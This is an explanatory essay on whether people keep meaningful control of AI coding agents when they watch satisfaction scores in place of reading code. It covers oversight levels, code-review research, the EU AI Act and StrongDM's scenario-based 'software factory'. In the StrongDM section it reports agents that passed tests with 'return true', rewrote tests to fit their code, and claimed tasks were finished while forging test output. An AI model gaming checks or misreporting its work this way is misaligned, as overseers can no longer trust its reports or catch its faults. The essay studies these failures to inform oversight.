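# Whether people keep meaningful control of AI systems when they watch scores instead of reading the work

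## The move from reading AI output to watching scores, and what meaningful control requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, an established criterion or a legal rule calls for it. The definition does not specify how much of the output anyone has to read.

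People have cut back their reading of AI output most visibly in software development. They use coding agents, which are AI models that write and edit files, run programs and correct their own errors over many steps with little instruction. At first, programmers approved each action an agent proposed. As the agents got better, programmers let them finish and then reviewed the result. Some later left most of the reviewing to automatic checks and looked only at the cases the checks flagged. A few teams have now stopped reading code. They write scenarios, which are end-to-end descriptions of something a user wants to do with the software. Other AI models judge how the finished program handles each scenario, and the people watch a satisfaction score, the fraction of runs that the judging models rate as likely to satisfy the user.

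People disagree about whether a team in that position still controls what it is building. The answer depends a good deal on what "control" means.

### The ladder of oversight

The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro set out this progression as a scale in January 2026. In *The Five Levels* he reports that he has watched dozens of companies struggle to put AI to work writing code, and that each one moved through the same tiers. He borrowed the format from the levels of driving automation that the US road-safety regulator drew up in 2013. There are really six levels, since the count starts at zero. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, a blog note on Shapiro's essay, summarises them roughly like this:

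| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person still reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Suggested snippets, one at a time |
| 1 | Coding intern | Everything; the AI writes only boilerplate and unimportant pieces |
| 2 | Junior developer | Every line, while programming alongside the model |
| 3 | Developer | Most of the code is the AI's, and reviewing it is a full-time job |
| 4 | Engineering team | Specifications and plans |
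| 5 | Dark software factory | No code at all |

The amount of reading rises up to level 3, where someone who used to write code spends the day going through a model's code, and then falls away over the next two levels. The word "dark" refers to a robot-run factory where the lights stay off because robots do not need to see. Shapiro knew only a handful of teams at level 5, each with fewer than five people. Willison had met one, which he later identified as the AI team at the software company StrongDM. Some of its members had worked for more than twenty years on systems with high reliability requirements, so inexperience does not explain their choice to work this way.

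Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, posted another scale, "Steps of AI Adoption", on 16 July 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe its upper end in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. At step 3, automatic reviews and control over the agents' inputs serve as guardrails, and people manage only by exception. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Anthropic's model Claude, and the person's job is to "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step includes any check that a human understands what the agents have built.

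Management by exception closely resembles watching a score, except that the manager sees individual cases when a check flags them, while someone watching a score may see none until an average moves.

### How much AI writes and how much people read

Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the 75% figure for his company, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave 80% for his. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing.

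The volume of code has grown along with the share. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic rightly warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the raw count is what matters for oversight, because somebody would have to read those lines.

None of these percentages measures how much of the code engineers read. Pichai added that engineers approved the code, and Anthropic says its engineers direct and review. But an engineer can approve a change without understanding it, and Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that publishes any measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce.

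Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that his colleagues were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he added. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. By roon's estimate, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are the accounts of three individuals, and Selsam's statement, written to warn about AI risk, naturally stresses the worrying side.

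Better evidence comes from open-source projects, where outsiders can count reviews and comments. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that other project members can review before accepting. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that at least one other person formally reviewed held steady at about 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines, however, fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest.

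Remarks per line fell by more than half, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers paid less attention overall. Regular contributors were submitting far more code by the end, with a median increase of 183%, so the total number of remarks may not have fallen. Reviewers may have been spreading the same attention over nearly three times as much code. Cleaner code also draws fewer remarks. Still, a company that counted only completed reviews would have missed the change, because the code was still being formally reviewed.

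AI models now do part of the reading. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic estimated from past claude.ai incidents that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human review, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them. The pressure to rely on it will grow, since Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review as fast as Claude writes. Anthropic's guide for customers, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, already lists review and testing among the stages that "still run at human speed".

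StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, holds that oversight has moved from reviewing code to designing scenarios and monitoring satisfaction. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a February 2026 article from Stanford Law School, says this "may prove sufficient". It may also mean that "confidence builds gradually, scrutiny fades", and people lose the skills they would need to catch a serious failure. People working this way can't tell for quite a while which of the two is happening, because in both cases the scores are high and nobody is reading the code.

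### Inspection, monitoring, complacency and bias

Direct inspection means that a person examines the work itself, such as code, and not only a report or score about it. A restaurant owner who tastes the soup before it leaves the kitchen is inspecting directly. Score monitoring means that a person watches aggregate measures of a system's results and looks closer only when they change. The owner is monitoring scores if she follows the restaurant's average online rating and goes into the kitchen only when it drops.

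Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, typically after it has worked well for a while. For example, a driver whose car has reliably warned him about vehicles in his blind spot for two years may stop glancing over his shoulder before changing lanes. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a driver may follow her navigation system into a street despite a closure sign at the entrance. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote an older definition of automation bias as using an automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

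Complacency and automation bias overlap, and writers don't always separate them. Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", people's tendency to become less careful after a long period without bad consequences, under the heading of automation bias. In a software team, for example, an engineer who hasn't opened the code in months because the score has stayed high is at risk of complacency. An engineer who dismisses a customer's bug report because the judge model, the AI model that rates each run, passed that feature is showing automation bias.

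A team that reads no code is not necessarily complacent, because complacency depends on the risk. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system performs reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. The team is complacent only if the remaining risk is larger than its checking allows for, and a team that has stopped reading the code will have difficulty estimating that risk.

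### What "meaningful control" has been taken to mean

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions.

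They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to act but still lack the information or the options to affect what matters, as when the whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also argue that people can control an outcome from a distance, through layers of technology, without deciding on each action shortly before it happens. For this, the system must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

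Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea adapts Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone uses a method M to find out whether a proposition P is true. M tracks P if two things hold:

- if P were false, M would not indicate that P is true;
- if P were true, M would indicate that it is.

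Both are claims about what *would* happen over a broad range of circumstances, and a good record so far does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the husky photographs did not. The classifier was detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

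A satisfaction score meets this requirement if it is high when the software does what its users need and would have been low had the software been failing them. A long run of high scores is weak evidence for the second condition. A silent defect, meaning a fault that passes every check the overseer sees, violates that condition because the score stays high despite the fault. Direct inspection has to meet the same requirement. A reviewer who would have approved a change whether or not it worked isn't tracking whether the software does what its users need.

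Tracing requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also recognise that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The same split could arise between a company that trains a coding model and a customer who ships the code it wrote.

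Tracing is easier for people who watch scores to satisfy in one way, because it can take into account what they chose or understood earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is also responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, an engineer who never reads the code might still satisfy the condition if she understood well enough, when she set up the process, what the score could catch and what it would miss. Much then depends on what "in a position to understand" means. An engineer who could open the code but never does is arguably in that position, at least for as long as she could still make sense of it.

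Sterz and colleagues come at the matter from a more practical side. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they ask what an overseer needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer can't, and neither can someone whose stop button doesn't work.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. This need not be perfect knowledge.
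- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which includes keeping their attention on the job. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, this condition fails.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so effective oversight requires moral responsibility and fitting intentions. These conditions are all matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

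A team that watches scores will usually have plenty of causal power, since it can halt its agents or withdraw a release. But it has epistemic access only to the extent that the score reflects what matters. A score that seldom changes is also about as dull to watch as the fleet of vehicles. The team's intentions can conflict too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also check the fairness of the software that ranks them. An engineer who wants to ship a product and also decides whether its score is high enough is in much the same position.

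Reading everything does not settle these doubts. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests, two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants often went through every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking selectively, such as by looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and recorded how people felt about the task, not how many errors each approach would catch, but they suggest that self-control can also fail when people read the work directly.

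Researchers disagree about whether watching aggregate results counts as oversight. Sterz and colleagues say that monitoring system performance is a separate duty an overseer may also have. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, explicitly allow monitoring to cover aggregated behaviour. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can correct or halt a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and then retrains or redesigns the system. This broader definition seems more useful here. It makes score monitoring a form of systemic oversight, and the dark factory is unusual because no person does the real-time part. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

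### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law turns some of these ideas into duties. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose current text appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

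- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Most of this matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, apart from fitting intentions, which have little direct counterpart in the text. They find the clause on automation bias out of place because it singles out one psychological effect among many. Making people aware of the bias is easier than removing its causes, and a legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with two of those causes, design and context.

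Article 14 does not generally require people to read a system's output, though it comes close for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The legislators evidently chose to reserve direct inspection for this narrow class of decisions. Elsewhere, well-designed score monitoring could in principle comply if it let people detect anomalies and stop the system in time.

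The article does not apply yet. The main group of high-risk duties was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act before then. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028. Even then, the article will govern high-risk systems in use, and it has no rule on how a company should check the ordinary software its coding agents write.

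### Four tests

The philosophical account, the four conditions and the legal text overlap enough to produce four tests, which apply equally to direct inspection and score monitoring. There is no separate test for fitting intentions, because neither method can supply them.

1. Can the overseer find out about a serious failure? The failure has to leave some trace in what the person sees. This is tracking in its simplest form, and for a score it depends on the scenarios, on the judge model, and on whether the agents have found ways to score well without doing the job.
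2. Can the overseer stay attentive enough to notice it? A warning does no good on a screen that people have stopped looking at. Here the condition at stake is self-control, and psychologists have far more to say about it than software engineers do.
3. Can the overseer understand the failure and correct it? Stopping a system takes causal power, and repairing it takes knowledge as well. A team can always go back to yesterday's version, but if nobody has read that one either, the fault may be in it too.
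4. Can the overseer answer for it? A name on a contract is not enough, since being responsible requires that the person had real knowledge and real options beforehand. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash. The study recorded what people felt, which is a different thing from what they were in fact responsible for. But overseers who don't feel that an outcome is theirs have less reason to go looking for trouble. *Don't blame me* adds that limited knowledge and influence may matter less where the overseer is there only to improve performance, so a team building a low-stakes tool can fail this test at less cost than one building security software.

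## What people find, and miss, when they read the work themselves

Software teams were reading each other's work in code review long before AI agents wrote any code. Anyone who wants to replace code review with a score needs to know what it achieves. The research is a little awkward for defenders of reading, because reviewers report fewer bugs than their colleagues expect. A good part of what a team gets from review is knowledge of its own code.

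### What a reviewer does

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised a procedure in which a group of programmers met and went through new code line by line. Most teams now use a lighter process. An author uploads a proposed change with a short description, and a colleague opens it in a tool that highlights the changed lines. The colleague comments on particular lines, the author replies or uploads a new version, and they repeat this until the colleague approves. Teams can set the tool to block unapproved changes.

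Suppose a programmer at an online shop adds free delivery on orders over €50. The reviewer asks whether the €50 is counted before or after a voucher is applied, and finds a defect because the programmer hadn't thought about vouchers. The reviewer also learns where the delivery rules are and why the threshold exists, so if customers later complain about delivery charges, two people can look into it instead of one. The reviewer would have learned this even if the code had been flawless.

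Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what it produced. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of programmers ranked it first. Yet only 78 of the comments, or 14%, concerned a defect, while more than twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logical slips, such as a wrong condition or an overlooked corner case. Six of the defect comments raised high-level problems and five raised security. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

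The 14% doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, because nobody in the study counted the defects they overlooked. It also doesn't measure the value of review, since one comment that stops a payment bug can justify a month of remarks about variable names.

Bacchelli and Bird say reviewers make few deeper findings because someone else's change is hard to understand. Programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other purpose of review. Most said they need longer to review unfamiliar files (91%) and that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed (82%). So understanding gained in one review helps reviewers find defects in the next. A team that stops reading and plans to start again if its score drops should expect its first reviews after the break to be shallow.

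The gain in understanding is harder to measure. Only 12 of the 570 comments explicitly passed on knowledge, for example by pointing the author to documentation, although all but one interviewee gave learning as a reason to review. Managers also wanted the team to know where the code was heading and did not want anyone to be able to change it "secretly".

### Whether review keeps bugs away from users

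McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, asked whether better-reviewed code has fewer bugs after release. They studied four releases from three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two toolkits for graphics and image analysis. They counted the bugs that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release, and controlled for factors such as the component's size, earlier bugs and number of occasional contributors.

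Coverage, the share of changes that went through review, helped explain defects in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, 87% of the components with defects had full coverage, but so did 90% of all components, so full coverage barely distinguished components with defects from the rest. Participation looked more promising. Among fully reviewed components, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. The model for Qt 5.0.0 predicted five additional defects in the worst case, where authors had approved at least 84% of their own changes.

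This result has not held up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed depending on which variables were in the model, and models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Size, earlier defects and authorship were the reliable predictors. Review measures seemed only indirectly connected with later defects. For instance, files with a history of defects also tended to have changes that nobody discussed. Krutauz and colleagues raised this with McIntosh, who thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

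Bodkin and colleagues cite the 2014 study as evidence that participation in review predicts quality, but after the replication it is weak evidence. The replication doesn't show that reading is useless, though. Chrome requires a review of every change, and Qt reviewed nearly everything, so neither project had much unreviewed code for comparison. These studies therefore can't show what happens to a team that stops reading altogether.

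### When an agent wrote the code

Research on AI-written code has so far measured the effort of review more than its results. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found no significant difference in how much revision agent-written and human pull requests needed. Reviewers spent a fair amount of effort checking that documentation and comments matched the code, because agents often updated one without the other. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. Neither finding suggests a dramatic change in the work or shows how many faults the reviewers missed.

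Often no person visibly takes part in reviewing code written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. Among those with any recorded review, AI agents were the only reviewers in 59% and people were the only reviewers in 10%. People wrote 28% of the comments. Maintainers may also read a change without leaving a record. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* notes that people who do take part are often steering the agent rather than judging its code independently.

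*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief gave his engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, with the help of AI. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and both output per engineer and the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without a comment. Yet the rate at which developers reverted changes stayed flat, as did fixes after merging.

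Visible quality held even as people scrutinized the code less, which is encouraging for anyone who would like to read less. But a flat revert rate on far more changes still means more reverts in total. Automated reviewers also took over part of the reading, so the code didn't go unread. Most of the rise in AI-written code came after November 2025, which left only a few months for problems to surface. Developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem, so a silent defect wouldn't change either measure. The measures also don't capture the understanding that people used to gain from reviewing.

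### How review rates can hold steady while reading thins out

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects, where the share of changes reviewed held steady but the number of comments per line fell by more than half. Their sample covered 2,135 repositories and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks.

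The review rate held steady largely because it records only whether a change was reviewed. If a project requires one approval per change, the rate will stay near the level the rule sets, whether the approver spends an hour on the change or ten seconds.

Meanwhile, the changes were getting longer. Going by the monthly figures, the average human-reviewed change had about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026 it had about 600 lines for changes with no trace of AI use and about 770 for changes with one. Earlier research advised against reviewing more than 200 lines an hour, a limit that McIntosh and colleagues used to identify rushed reviews. At that speed, reading the average change would have taken just under two hours in early 2024. By June 2026 it would have taken about three hours, or nearly four if the change showed traces of AI use. Some of the extra lines may be in generated files, which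 the analysis counted but people seldom read line by line.

In the same figures, comments per reviewed change fell by only roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to about 1.1 in June 2026. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore comes from changes getting larger.

Accounts that submit changes in bulk had less review to begin with. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters they studied. These accounts produced about 5% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of the fleet changes at the start, but 20% in June 2026. From October 2025 onwards, 3–7% received any comment on a specific line. However, nobody classified what the fleet changes contained, and some may have needed little reading. The fall also seems to come largely from a few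 busy repositories. With repositories weighted by their number of core contributors, the review rate for fleet changes is about 44% in June 2026, close to the January 2024 rate, though the margins of error are wide.

Comment counts are only a rough measure of reviewers' attention. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing leaves no comment, and a remark about a blank line counts as much as one about a security hole. Bodkin and colleagues left out the summary that a reviewer may write at the end. The counts also miss conversations, and at Microsoft reviewers went to talk to the author in person 20–40% of the time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that machine comments can make review effort look greater than it is, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments. Bodkin and colleagues excluded the bots they could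 identify, but a person who pastes an AI model's remarks under their own name still counts as a human reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues treat such metrics as hints about where to look. To find out what people understand, they propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to an auditor.

### What Anthropic's bug analysis implies about human review

Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This doesn't show that Claude reviews code better than people do, because the sample includes only bugs that people had let through, and they necessarily score zero on it.

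Anthropic's estimate doesn't show how many bugs a company would catch if its engineers stopped reading the code. Suppose the code contains 100 bugs and the engineers catch 70. An automated reviewer that catches a third of the remaining 30 brings the total to 80. If the engineers then stop reading, the total depends on how many of the 70 bugs they caught the reviewer would also find. If it would find all of them, the company still catches 80. If it would find only 20, the company catches 30. The estimate also lacks a false-alarm rate, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug.

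The result provides very little evidence about whether an automated reviewer could replace human ones. It does show that engineers whom Anthropic counts among the best in the world at building such systems missed faults that were visible in the code. These faults reached users, so any tests Anthropic was running missed them too. Because the automated reviewer works by reading code, the result supports reading the code, though not necessarily having people read it.

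### Basecamp 5

A reviewer can also approve each change for good reasons while the changes together make the program worse. David Heinemeier Hansson, chief technology officer of 37signals and creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, described something like this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *DHH* episode (August 2026). Early in 2026, in the final stretch before releasing version 5 of its project-management tool Basecamp, 37signals let its designers build features with AI agents. Many of the resulting pull requests "individually perhaps could have been justified for a hot moment", he said, but together they "destroyed the architecture of the system". People then had to clean it up by hand.

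A program's architecture is how its parts divide up the work. Suppose every screen in a program uses one shared piece of code to display dates, but an agent building a new feature writes its own version. The feature works, and a reviewer who sees only that change might well accept it. After twenty such features, there are twenty ways to display a date, and anyone who wants to change the format has to find them all. In 37signals' *AI challenges in software development* (July 2026), Hansson complained that an agent will write 700 lines where 35 would do. A human developer might have offered 90% of the feature with 10% of the complexity, but the agents built what the designers asked for.

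It isn't clear how carefully anyone had reviewed these changes. Hansson said in July that the company had merged AI output straight into the codebase a couple of times and regretted it. Its eventual rule was that a senior programmer should review designers' and junior programmers' changes to the Ruby and JavaScript code, and might throw them all away. So the problem was, to some extent, too little review. But the damage he describes built up across many changes, and even a careful reviewer would have trouble seeing it by looking at one change at a time. Someone has to read the larger structure of the code.

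Tests of behaviour would probably not have helped. Hansson said in On Rails' *DHH* (June 2026) that he could run Basecamp 5's large test suite in 60 seconds. By his account, the AI output that senior programmers rejected worked, but it would have hurt performance, security or the architecture. It would have passed a scenario in which a user tries the new feature and is pleased with it.

Untidy architecture seems to cause trouble for agents as well as people. Part of Hansson's complaint was that the code was no longer pleasant for people to work in, and a team that reads no code might reply that this doesn't matter to agents. But he also described designers getting caught in a loop in which the agent fixed one thing and broke two or three others. These failures would eventually lower a satisfaction score, but only after the disorder had spread through the code.

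Hansson adds that things have changed a good deal since February. He wrote none of the code by hand for the latest version of Omarchy, his edition of the Linux operating system. He reviewed the overall structure of all the code, read the critical parts line by line, and left much of the interface code unread. These are one programmer's recollections, without measurements, but he is enthusiastic about AI agents and still chose to read the parts where a mistake would do the most harm.

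### Behaviour nobody thought to test for

People write tests for situations they have thought of. At the online shop, someone might test that a customer who orders €60 of goods gets free delivery, and the new code would pass. A person reading that code might notice that it also copies the customer's address into a publicly readable log file. Nobody would have written a test for this because nobody knew the log existed, though writing one takes five minutes once someone has seen it.

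Catching the small logical errors that Bacchelli and Bird found is more valuable than it looks. An author who overlooks a corner case in the code has probably not written a test for it either. A second reader might catch it because they come to the code with different assumptions.

Reviewers can also miss problems when they read the code. After Basecamp 5 came out, some customers had performance problems because they had thousands of entries in a part of the product where 37signals expected few. The company's own account held no such data, and a reviewer could easily have read the relevant code and seen nothing wrong. Customers notice problems like that when they use the software, and a team that has stopped reading the code can add a test scenario the day after the first complaint. But complaints may never reveal that customers' addresses are in a public log file, because those customers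 may never find out.

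## How oversight by scenarios and satisfaction scores works

A team that doesn't read its code can still look for faults by running the software and watching what happens to the people who use it. The hard part is doing this thoroughly and finding the faults before customers do. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), which StrongDM published on 6 February 2026, describes the company's "Software Factory", in which AI agents write programs, run them and revise them until they work, and no person reviews the code.

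Justin McCarthy, then StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team in July 2025 with his colleagues Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. Their rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, has "room for improvement".

He traces the idea to October 2024, when Anthropic released a second version of its Claude 3.5 model. Before then, agents working alone for long stretches had accumulated misunderstandings, made-up functions and duplicate code until the product collapsed. With the new model, he writes, correct work began to build on itself over long runs, where errors had done so before. He gives no measurements for this, but the two rules depend on it because nobody reviews the code afterwards to fix mistakes.

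The process has roughly six steps, and people make decisions at most of them:

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | An idea for a product or feature | A description of what the software should do | What to build, and within what limits |
| Build | The description, and feedback from earlier runs | Code | Nothing about individual lines |
| Write scenarios | Knowledge of what users do | End-to-end stories, often stored away from the code | Which situations matter |
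| Simulate | Documentation and observed behaviour of outside services | Working copies of those services | Which services to copy, and how faithfully |
| Judge | A scenario and the record of one run | A verdict on that run | What should count as satisfying the user |
| Score | All the verdicts | One fraction | Whether it is high enough |

### From a specification to code

In an invented example, a company wants software that removes employees' access to its systems when they leave. The company keeps staff accounts in Okta, a sign-in service, and uses Slack for messages, Jira for tracking tasks and Google Drive for files.

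The factory starts from a "seed", which, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*, can be a formal specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. Here, a product manager writes a seed of two sentences. When an administrator deactivates someone in Okta, the software must remove that person's access to Slack, Jira and Google Drive within five minutes. When someone changes teams, it must remove only the access they no longer need.

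Someone had to decide that five minutes is soon enough to cut off a former employee's access. An angry former employee can download a lot of files in that time, and the agents can't look up how much of that risk the company will accept.

Seeds can be far more detailed. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, gives the example of Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory. When StrongDM released it to the public, the repository held three documents that specify the program meticulously, but no code. In an accompanying note, StrongDM told readers to give the documents to their own coding agent.

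The agents turn the seed into a program. They write code, run it, read the error messages and revise, without stopping for anyone's approval.

### "return true"

McCarthy's team made little progress until it added tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer. In the example, a test might deactivate an employee called Maria, then call a function named `access_removed`, which should return "true" if she is locked out.

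An agent can pass this test by writing a function that checks whether Maria can still sign in, or one that contains only the line `return true` and so gives the same answer for everybody. The test passes even though Maria can still open the finance folder.

StrongDM's agents took shortcuts of this kind. McCarthy blames both how narrow the tests are and where teams keep them. If a test sits in the same codebase as the program, an agent can rewrite the test to match the code, or rewrite the code so that it passes trivially. Chauhan describes the same problem in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), and adds that an agent may report a task as finished and forge test output to support the claim. He recommends keeping the check out of reach of the agent being checked.

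The `return true` that led StrongDM to adopt scenarios was a fault any programmer would have noticed within seconds of opening the file. But the team had ruled out reading the code, and it needed a check that the agents couldn't edit.

### Scenarios and simulated services

The team often stores its scenarios outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep back from a model during training so that they can test it on something new. For the access feature, the team might write three:

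1. Leaver: an administrator deactivates Maria in Okta at 17:00. At 17:05 she tries Slack, Jira and Google Drive, and can't get into any of them.
2. Outage: an administrator deactivates Tom while Jira is down. The software warns the administrator, keeps trying, and removes Tom's access within five minutes of Jira's return.
3. Transfer: Priya moves from finance to sales. She loses the finance folder but can go on using Slack throughout.

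Each scenario starts with an action and ends with what a person can or can't do, so writing `return true` won't help the agents. In a scenario where Maria tries to sign in, they would have to fake the result of her attempt.

Choosing these stories is probably the most consequential thing people do in the factory. An access key that Maria created last year for a small program of her own might still work after her account closes. None of the three stories has her use such a key, and no run will try it if nobody thinks of it. A caption in McCarthy's article mentions "synthetic scenario curation", which suggests that AI models draft at least some scenarios and people select and edit them.

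The team can't easily run these stories on the real services. It can't take Jira down for ten minutes, and thousands of test employees signing in and out would hit usage limits and trigger abuse detection. So it built working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe.

Coding agents made the copies. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's API, the interface through which other programs use it, and had the agent build a self-contained imitation with a simple user interface. Taylor later explained that, to keep the copies faithful, the team aimed to make them fully compatible with the ready-made client libraries programmers use to connect to popular services.

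StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds a further check, in which the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. How much that proves depends on how hard the team looks. The real service can also change the following week, and Chauhan lists copies that slowly drift from the original among the ways a factory fails. Suppose the real Jira let people who were already signed in keep working for another hour, while the copy signed them out at once. Maria's scenario would pass in every run against the copy, even though she would keep her access to the real Jira for another hour.

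### From trajectories to a score

Each run of a scenario produces a trajectory, a record of what the simulated people did and how the software responded. A judge model reads the scenario and the trajectory and decides whether the result would probably satisfy the user.

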